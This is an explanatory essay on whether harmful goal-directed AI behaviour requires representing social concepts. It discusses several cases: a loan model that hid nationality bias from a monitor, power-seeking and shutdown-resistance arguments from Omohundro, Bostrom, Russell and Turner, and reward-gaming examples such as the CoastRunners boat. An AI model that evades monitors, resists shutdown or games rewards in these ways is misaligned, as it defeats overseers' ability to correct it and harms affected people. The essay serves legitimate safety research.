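# Does dangerous goal-directed behaviour require a system to represent abstract social concepts?

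## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a machine must represent internally before it can do harm in pursuit of a goal. Some hold that the behaviours people fear most, such as a machine lying to its supervisor or taking control from its owners, depend on ideas about what people believe, what they will permit and how to get round them. Others hold that a system under enough pressure to score well can develop the same behaviours without such ideas, much as stick insects evolved to look like twigs. The dispute has run since about 2008, and much of it arises because the two sides use words differently.

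A language model trained in 2025 to assess loan applications shows the difficulty on a small scale. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this model, which other researchers trained. The model writes a summary of each application, and a second copy of it reads the summary and makes the decision. The researchers used synthetic data in which favouring certain nationalities earned a higher score, and they added a monitor that penalised any summary mentioning nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically without mentioning nationality, so the monitor did not penalise the summaries and the decisions were still biased.

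On one description, the model deceives its monitor: it conceals what it is doing from something that would object. On another, certain wordings scored well in training and the model repeats them. Both descriptions fit the summaries. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex to be nearer the truth, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take further experiments to tell. In a real bank, the rejected applicants would be no better off either way. (The same pair of descriptions fits a simulated robot hand that fooled the people scoring it, an older and more famous case.)

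### Goals, rewards and ideas about minds

*Reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. For the loan model, it is the score for the decision minus the monitor's penalty. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to choose actions from what it observes, such as the loan model's rule for turning an application into a summary. An *optimiser* is a process that selects whatever scores higher on a measure, as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) did with the wording of the summaries. A *social concept* is an idea about minds or relations between them, such as belief, deception, authority, power over others or being watched. The idea that a monitor will read this summary and think it harmless would be a social concept. The loan model also has to track nationality, but nationality is not a social concept in this sense because the model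 can track it without representing what anyone thinks.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that reliably brings about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by running the heater longer when someone opens a window. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test for calling something an agent: roughly, it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake would keep chilling a cold room, so on its own it fails this test. The loan model is harder to classify. If the monitor had penalised critical language from the start, training would probably have produced a model that passed the hint along some other way. But the finished model might be unable to adapt like this, because the adjusting can happen in the optimiser while the resulting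 policy is fixed.

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that any such test is objective. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with inputs and outputs can be described in terms of some goal, and which goals count as meaningful depends on a reference point that someone has to choose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. These arguments apply more strongly to the general question of whether a system is an agent than to the narrower question of whether a particular outcome survives a particular disturbance. If the outcome and disturbance are specified in advance, anyone can check, for example by altering the monitor's rule and seeing whether the biased decisions continue. Someone still has to choose the outcome, but that choice is fairly straightforward when the subject is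 harm.

### Three grades of representation

Whether a system "has" a social concept depends on how strictly we define "has". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes internal states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a form another part of the system could use, and states that the system does use. To discuss dangerous machines, we also need a weaker grade for information that shows up only in behaviour, and we can combine the review's first two grades. The resulting three grades are information visible in behaviour, information decodable from the internal state, and information the system uses.

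Information is visible in behaviour when an outsider can recover it by watching what the system does, helped by predictions about what it will do in new situations. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece steps aside to open a line for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. Yet nothing inside the program has to represent "discovered attack", because the search may produce each one separately. Their extreme case is a giant table of stored answers, some of which are lies by any outside standard. The storage has no pattern that would let anyone predict the next lie by looking inside the table.

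Information is decodable when an outside observer can read it from the system's internal state. Researchers usually test for this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activity and measuring its accuracy on examples it has not seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how neural networks work, lists several ways this accuracy can mislead: the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, later layers of the network may never use what the probe found, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Baker and colleagues make a related point about the eye. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but in such a tangled form that extracting it takes much further processing, so whether the output "represents" the object depends on how powerful a decoder one allows.

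A system uses information when that information affects what the system does, and showing this takes an intervention. The requirements in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) include that removing the information should make the system worse at its task, and that inserting it where it does not belong should make the system err as if it were true. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which traces these criteria to a 2023 paper by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, drops the requirement about error as superfluous. Both papers explicitly distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.

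In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how far decodability and causality can separate. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features, to rank features by how closely they matched an existing probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting those shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for matching the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

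Selecting the features on half of the data and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%. Of 90 flips in one batch, 86 went from "True" to "False", with no gain in accuracy, so the shared features push the answer towards "False". This is good evidence that the features causally affect the answer, but no evidence that the model has a concept of deceiving someone.

Probes can also miss information that a system uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks trained to count objects. In their middle layers, swapping certain pieces of internal activity changed the count, even though probes could recover little about it there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but swapping did not change it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. From here on, "representation" means information in use,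 the grade that helps explain why a system acts as it does.

### Functional and intentional deception

Deception is the social concept the two camps disagree about most often, and biologists had to sort out its meanings long before language models existed. Females of several firefly species in the genus *Photuris* answer the courtship flashes of males from other species, then try to catch and eat the males that approach. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of one such species in a Mexican forest. In 83 of 92 observations, a female exchanged signals with at least one male of the prey species, and the more exchanges she had, the more males came within striking distance. Only 9 observations ended in a capture. In some *Photuris* species, a single female can copy the replies of several other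 species, depending on which male she is answering.

None of this is deception by the usual philosophical standard. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this standard requires the deceiver to cause a false belief on purpose, and fireflies presumably have no purposes concerning beliefs. Biologists mostly use a broader definition, *functional deception*, in which a sender's signal misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from the receiver being misled. The benefit separates deception from accident, because natural selection can maintain a signal that benefits its sender. *Intentional deception* is sending a signal in order to create a false belief.

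Even "misleads" need not involve a mind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as log₂(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)), that is, by how much the signal shifts the probability of that state. If a flash raises the probability of "female of my own species" from a quarter to a half, it carries one bit, and if the sender is a predator, that bit is misinformation. Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but find Skyrms's formula too broad. For example, an honest signal that rules out one of three equally likely states raises the probability of each of the other two from a third to a half, and since one of those is false, the formula counts the signal as carrying misinformation. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, dispute the benefit requirement instead, arguing that a deceptive trait needs only the function of causing misinformation,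 whoever gains from it. For a system in training, the two definitions will rarely differ in what they count as deceptive, since reward keeps a misleading signal in the system's repertoire.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) brought the functional definition into AI, counting higher reward as a benefit and adding withholding a signal as a way to deceive. The definition's stated advantage is that nobody has to decide whether the machine has intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also adopt functional definitions. The loan model clearly meets the definition. Nationality played a part, but the monitor receives a summary that never mentions it. The monitor lets the summary pass, which would be the right response if nationality had played no part, and the model's reward goes up.

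To detect intentional deception, one has to vary what the target believes. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have a view of what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining even when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. The equivalent test for the loan model would be to tell it, without retraining, that the monitor now looks for critical language, and see whether its summaries change.

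Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because language models easily adopt roles and a new prompt can change what the model treats as true. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recall Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. They want researchers to use control conditions to rule out simpler explanations before using words like "pretending". This is sound advice about attributing thoughts to machines, but the behaviour may be just as harmful if a simpler explanation is correct.

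### Three claims and what would refute them

The strict claim is that goal-directed behaviour can cause harm only if the system represents social concepts. A single system would refute this if it reliably brought about a harmful outcome, adjusted when circumstances changed, and clearly represented nothing about anyone's mind. Such an absence is hard to prove because probes can miss so much. The most convincing cases will be systems too simple to hold social concepts, or systems whose inputs and training never gave them anything about minds to learn. A defender might reply that any system whose behaviour misleads people represents deception. But this reply lowers the required grade of representation to information visible in behaviour, which makes the strict claim true by definition and useless to an engineer.

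The scale claim is more modest. It allows that systems without social concepts can do local damage, but holds that harm above some threshold requires such concepts. A system that lacked them and still caused harm above the threshold would refute the claim. The threshold has to be fixed beforehand, and a count of victims is a poor choice, since a thousand banks could install the same biased loan model and harm a great many people without the model representing any social concept. The more interesting version of the claim concerns harm that people notice and try to stop but cannot. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) put human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over civilisation's course at the far end of the scale, and they argue that none of these requires a conscious, hostile or ill-intentioned machine. Their argument does not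 refute the scale claim, because a system can lack all hostility and still need an accurate model of how people will respond to it. They also list strategic competence among the conditions for catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. Nobody has observed harm of that size from an AI, so for now the evidence has to come from theory, simulation and extrapolation from smaller cases.

The influence claim is that social concepts are not necessary for dangerous goal-directed behaviour, but do shape how harm arises and spreads in the systems people now build. It would be false if the strict claim were true. It would also fail if researchers removed or strengthened these concepts, inside a network or in its training data, and found that harmful behaviour kept the same frequency, form and spread. One null result would not be enough, because the intervention might not have changed the concept, but several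 would be strong evidence against the claim if researchers showed each time that the concept had changed.

The strict claim entails the scale claim, but not vice versa, so a small counterexample can refute the strict claim without refuting the scale claim. The scale claim and the influence claim can both be true.

Which of these claims is true affects what developers should do. If the strict claim were true, a system that learned nothing about people would be safe. Developers could remove human psychology from the training data or use one of the designs that avoid modelling humans, and they could certify a finished network as safe if a reliable search found no social concepts in it. If the strict claim is false, such a system can still exploit any gap between what its designers measure and what they want, so someone has to keep checking the actual outcomes. If only the scale claim is true,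 keeping a system from learning about people would protect against the worst cases but would not help the loan applicants. If the influence claim is true, changing what a model learns about deception or power can make harm more or less likely but cannot rule it out.

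## Power-seeking derived from goals alone, 2008 to 2021

The oldest argument against the strict claim concerns a machine that has a goal of any kind and can foresee some of the results of its actions. Proponents conclude that such a machine would steal and resist shutdown, without assuming that it has any idea of what people think. In 2008 the argument was an informal story about a chess robot. By 2021 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science, and several colleagues had turned part of it into a theorem. Some critics reply that no machine will seek power unless somebody designs it to. Others accept that power is useful for almost any goal but deny that anything catastrophic follows.

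### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and presented it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His main example in the talk was a robot that only plays chess. He published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

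The robot chooses the actions it expects to win it the most games, and it can't win any with the power off. If it can foresee that pulling out the plug cuts the power, it will rate any plan that keeps the plug in above any plan that ends with it out, so it will protect the plug. Omohundro later condensed this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to friends, although members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

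At the step about the plug, the argument assumes that the robot can predict physical events. The robot has to predict a person's behaviour only when it expects someone to keep reaching for the plug. According to Omohundro's restatement in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a robot that believes the roboticist will persist has a motive to stop the roboticist permanently, since nothing in a simple chess objective counts against murder. This robot has a *human model*, meaning a part that predicts what people will think, approve of or do, but it needs no social concept to have a motive to resist. It would be enough to record that a certain moving object has approached five times and that the power has gone off each time. Ideas about the roboticist's mind would allow subtler methods, such as playing along until everyone has gone home. The robot might well need such ideas to succeed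 against a determined roboticist who sees what is happening and cuts the cable from another room.

The drive to acquire resources involves people even less. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a system that can foresee their usefulness will try to get more of them. Omohundro points out that the system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in the process. It can hurt people without including them in its predictions.

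Omohundro also expected these systems to protect their own goals. A system that can rewrite its software benefits from each improvement for the rest of its existence, but it loses just as much, by its present standards, if a rewrite accidentally changes its goals. It therefore has reason to study itself closely, write its goals down explicitly and guard them against tampering. Omohundro says that for this to apply, the system must have "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions".

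He allowed a few exceptions, and one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, requires ideas about other minds. In a conflict, a system might add revenge to its goals and let its opponent see the change, because the new goal deters the opponent only if the opponent believes the system has it.

### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument the name most people now use, *instrumental convergence*. The thesis is that the same means serve many different final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the agents he discussed have foresight by definition.

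In the case of survival, he begins with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make its goal more likely to be achieved if it is still around to act. An intelligent agent will probably notice this, and a more intelligent one is more likely to. It then has a reason to survive, even if its designers gave it no desire to. Noticing this requires the agent to predict how its own survival would affect its goal, and that prediction doesn't involve anyone else.

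Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an emotional pull. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but few would call that a drive.

Bostrom gives many examples of considerations that can outweigh an instrumental reason. New technology takes resources to develop and learn, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. He also weakens a step in Omohundro's argument. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences before rivals could exploit them. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles for nothing. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by keeping some of its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit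 them.

As in Omohundro's version, other minds appear mainly in the qualifications, not in the basic reasons for seeking survival and resources. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that trading partners can trust it, or it might find that competitors have already taken the resources it would otherwise have sought.

An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to count them repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep acquiring resources if doing so has no downside and it has no better use for them.

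Bostrom's most alarming example is an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them. Forming that expectation means forecasting how a conflict with humanity would go, which is much harder than predicting the effect of pulling out a plug. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later made a requirement of this kind explicit and called it *strategic awareness*.) Bostrom's argument therefore counts against the strict claim, but his example of a catastrophe is consistent with the scale claim.

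### Dominance as a social instinct

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people expect machines to seek power because people are primates. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance because clever individuals among our ancestors could use their intelligence to gain social dominance and so have more offspring. They argued that AI systems did not go through natural selection and never had to evolve a survival instinct.

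LeCun and Zador cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In an extract published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he attributes the fear to a muddled conception of intelligence that owes much to "a Nietzschean will to power". In Pinker's view, humans combine reasoning with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and an engineer has no need to reproduce that combination.

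This objection shares its first premise with Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had paired instrumental convergence with an *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. LeCun and Zador say much the same when they separate intelligence from goals, but they disagree with Bostrom about whether an intelligent system would seek power as a means to its goals. The elephants show that a clever animal can lack any wish to dominate for its own sake, which is useful for machine designers to know, but not that it will tolerate an obstacle to something it wants. Male orangutans, for example, sometimes fight over access to females.

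When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied by describing a toy *Markov decision process*. This is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, made up of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. The example also includes a "human" who has a small chance of switching the robot off, and a button that the robot can press to switch off the human. Under the best policy, the robot presses the button.

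For example, suppose the trip takes ten steps and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). If it first spends an extra step pressing the button, it succeeds 99% of the time, because it is at risk only during that step. Pressing the button is therefore better unless the delay or the button itself carries a penalty, even if the human is far less likely to intervene.

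This problem represents the human only as a 1% chance attached to each step. The robot has no representation of what the human believes, or of the human's authority to switch it off. It also has no hatred or survival instinct, which was Russell's point. On paper, this is a counterexample to the strict claim, but a small one, because Russell wrote the button and its effect into the problem, and a real robot would have to find its own way of disabling someone.

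LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. He said that adding a term to the objective that penalises harm would fix the problem. This is true in the numerical example, where pressing the button raises the chance of coffee by about 0.086, so a penalty worth a tenth of a cup would stop the robot from pressing it. He added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself after it delivers the coffee, that people could build a second machine specialised in disabling the first, and that instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones.

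The penalty works because the designer knows about the button. Russell worried about harms that designers leave out of an objective because they have not thought of them, and he gave Facebook as a real example. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and he took this as evidence that people correct objectives when bad effects appear. Russell took it as evidence that a company full of capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions are fair. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the two mainly disagreed about whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He worried that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time for correction.

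(Bostrom's paperclip counter also applies to the coffee. A robot that is not quite certain it delivered the right cup has a reason to stay switched on and check.)

Zador raised a different difficulty, which is that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, so a robot that is less than omnipotent will usually have better options. This matters for the question of social concepts because a robot can take retaliation into account only if its model of people includes more than a fixed chance that somebody will reach for the switch. A robot with a better model might hold back where Russell's simple robot would press the button and suffer retaliation, but it might equally choose a moment when nobody could retaliate.

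The exchange did not support the idea that a machine needs an instinct for dominance before it will resist shutdown, since Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had not assumed such an instinct. It left open how many of the objectives people might actually give a machine would make it resist.

### Counting reward functions

In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already tried to make the argument mathematical. They modelled the universe as a set of regions, with an agent that moves resources between them and cares about the state of each region separately. Roughly, the agent does not mind draining a region to which it is indifferent, and prefers to do so if the resources would serve its goals better elsewhere. Any people living in that region then lose their resources to an agent that does not take them into account. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of this line of work, describes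 the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

Turner and colleagues took a more general approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They asked what share of possible reward functions have a best policy that avoids shutdown. Thorstad carefully explains their result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) before criticising it.

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which each state *s* has a reward *R*(*s*). A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the total discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* would collect under the best policy for *R*. The power of the state is then

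Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is an average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because an agent cannot change the state it is already in, and the factor at the front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. In words, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over all the goals it might have.

In a simple example, an agent has two possible moves. One switches it off permanently, and the other leads to a junction where it can choose to go to A, B or C and stay there. Each of the four end states gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough that the extra step through the junction doesn't matter.

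The best policy chooses shutdown only if the off state has the highest of the four rewards. The off state ranks first in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the best policy avoids shutdown and goes to the junction in the other 18, or three-quarters of cases. The power of the off state is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2. The power of the junction is the average of the largest of three draws. All three fall below *x* with probability *x*³, so the largest has density 3*x*², and its average is the integral of 3*x*³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. With *n* places beyond the junction, the share of cases in which the best policy avoids shutdown and the power of the junction are both *n*/(*n* + 1). With 99 such places, the best policy chooses shutdown in one case out of 100.

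The general proof uses symmetry. In any of the six orders where the off state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's gives an order where A has the highest reward. Swapping with B's or C's instead gives two more orders where staying on is better. So each assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best option corresponds to three that make staying on better. This part of the argument does not depend on the uniform distribution.

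Turner and colleagues extended the idea to any environment in which one state offers a relabelled copy of everything that another offers. For each policy, they record how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every record available from one state into a record available from another, then the second state offers at least as many options, and it has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. A further theorem states that the best policy also tends to choose the move that leads to the larger set of options, provided that the agent has no other way to reach either set. (The example with the junction strictly falls under a corollary for agents that maximise their long-run average reward.)

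"Most" here refers to a count of relabellings. For any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its relabellings favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. Turning this count into a probability requires assuming that the relabellings are equally likely, as the independent draws in the example ensure.

The other assumptions are also strong. The policy must be optimal, so either the agent or the process that produced it has in effect predicted every consequence perfectly. Shutdown must be a single state that the agent never leaves. Extrapolating from the theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

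Within these limits, the result suggests that an agent can avoid shutdown without representing power. The theorist calculates the junction's figure of 3/4 by averaging over many possible goals, but the agent has only one reward function. Its best policy may be just two instructions: at the start, go to the junction; at the junction, go to B. Neither instruction represents power, options or a person who could switch the agent off, so a researcher could search the agent for a representation of power and correctly find none.

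*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) makes a similar point by separating several notions of power. An agent has *goal agnostic power* if an observer who doesn't know its goal would consider it likely to get what it wants. This notion helps with forecasting, but the agent itself has no use for the observer's estimates. An agent instead has reason to seek *goal robust power*, the ability to reach its own goal even if circumstances change, as a traveller with money for a taxi can still catch a flight when the bus breaks down. The power that people fear is *resource control power*, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.

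Levinstein and Rushing think that a capable agent will predictably seek robustness, but they are much less sure that it will seek control of resources. They note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming President of the United States because the job would interfere with the rest of their lives. An AI might need people to trade with or might see them as a threat, and nobody can say which without knowing its goals and capabilities. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

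### Retargetable and trained agents

Two later papers tried to drop the assumption of optimality, since real systems are not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced it with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing its parameters, such as the rewards it responds to, can redirect it from one outcome to another. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce the same tendency to seek power for most parameter settings.

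The result requires little competence, so it covers many imperfect systems. In the example with four end states, an agent that always headed for the end state with the lowest reward would also avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, since the off state comes last in only 6. But an agent that tossed a coin at the start would choose shutdown half the time, because changing the rewards would not change its choice. The result also depends heavily on how many end states lie on each side of the first choice, which the theorist decides when drawing up the model.

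In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár examined how training affects power-seeking. They assumed that an agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. All such goals assign the same value to situations that training covered, but they can assign different values to others. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent facing a new choice between shutting down and carrying on is likely to carry on. If the agent in the example had never met any of the four end states in training, all 24 orders would remain possible and the original count would still apply. If its training had included shutdown and rewarded it more than any other option, the count could no longer be used to predict what this agent will do.

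Thorstad notes that these extensions, like the original theorem, concern agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Neither paper proves that an agent will try to take power away from people.

### From useful to catastrophic

That gap is the main subject of Thorstad's later paper. He distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they are likely to pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's definition moves from goal realization to goal pursuit with the single word "implying", and the argument for an existential threat requires catastrophic goal pursuit.

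Thorstad uses his own case to show that an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, most people would not want to rule the world even if they thought they could. To establish the catastrophic claim, one has to show that an AI would give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or would value something else so highly that achievable gains outweighed it. Slightly misaligned goals are not enough, since an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry.

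He then argues that the theorems do not close the gap. An agent with power in Turner's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and one of those goals might be to save the whales. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a partly similar result by another route. He found that even if someone picked an agent's desires at random, rationality would bias the agent towards leaving less to chance and preserving those desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

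One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with four end states, replacing the single off state with nine Dreamland states gives twelve end states, and the best policy goes to Dreamland in 9 cases out of 12. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland without resisting.

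Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case designers have an easy fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with the second reply, but it undermines the original count, which also treated the number of states as a guide to what agents will value. The objection defeats any attempt to infer a probability directly from the theorem. It is weaker against Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which avoids shutdown because it could not then fetch the coffee, and would avoid Dreamland for the same reason.

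His other main objection is that relabelling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. If designers reliably train a system to value shutdown at 2 and the other three end states at less than 1, it will always choose shutdown, even though 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those values to the four end states would favour staying on. Thorstad compares the system to a person who meets an old lady at a crossing and would much rather help her than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things the person might do would increase the share of relabelled values that favour a crime, but it would not make the old lady any less safe.

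The comparison works only to the extent that training shapes a machine's values as dependably as upbringing shapes most people's, which is what Russell and LeCun disagreed about. Thorstad (2024) observes that theorems that assume nothing about designers can show at most that designers should exercise some judgement. That seems to be a correct reading of the mathematics, but it does not refute Omohundro's original position, because he only described tendencies that designers would have to counteract.

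Thorstad also questions a well-known example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it induces tumours in every living person to run its trials faster. He replies that such a misreading looks plausible for a system whose designers have to write its goal as a formula, but much less so for one that understands human morality and instructions. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

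If he is right, the influence claim holds, but in the opposite direction from the one people usually have in mind. Ideas about people and what they would object to would make a system safer, because it would be less prone to crude misreadings of a goal. He makes the point more sharply in his earlier paper, with what he calls the *wise fool* problem. The agents in these arguments are wise enough to overcome determined human opposition, yet too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so. This is a serious objection to the scale claim, because a system that understands people well enough to defeat them probably also understands why they would mind.

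The reply is that an agent can understand a norm without being moved by it, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty very well and still deceive people. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that a belief about what is good cannot produce action without some desire. He adds that his own thesis does not depend on this view, because an agent could have other desires strong enough to override any motivation the belief produced. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He grants that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation, but insists that they would have to make that argument.

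Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is better evidence of understanding than of motivation. He had already described the plan's horrors when he asked the model about it, whereas Russell's system would have had to notice them unprompted while searching for faster trials. GPT-4o also had no incentive to cause tumours and no means of doing so. A better test would give a system an incentive to break a norm that it can explain, then strengthen or weaken its representation of the norm and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers could begin to run such tests only from about 2023, when they learned to find and alter concepts inside language models.

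## Simple optimisers that trick, collude and manipulate, 2016 to 2020

The theorems about power-seeking assume that a policy is optimal or easy to redirect, and they don't show whether a real learning process would produce one. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers described much simpler systems that had actually learned or evolved to do things people describe in social terms, such as tricking an evaluator or colluding with a rival. None of these systems had a plausible way of representing anyone's mind. They are therefore a more direct test of the strict claim than a thought experiment about a chess robot, but only where their behaviour was harmful, which it often wasn't.

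### Loopholes in games and tests

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the underside without stacking the blocks.

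A more famous case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress towards the finish. They assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

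To do this, the agent needed information about where the targets were and when they would return, but it did not have to represent the fact that anyone wanted a race. The researchers could see the boat going round in circles, so nobody was deceived, and nobody was harmed.

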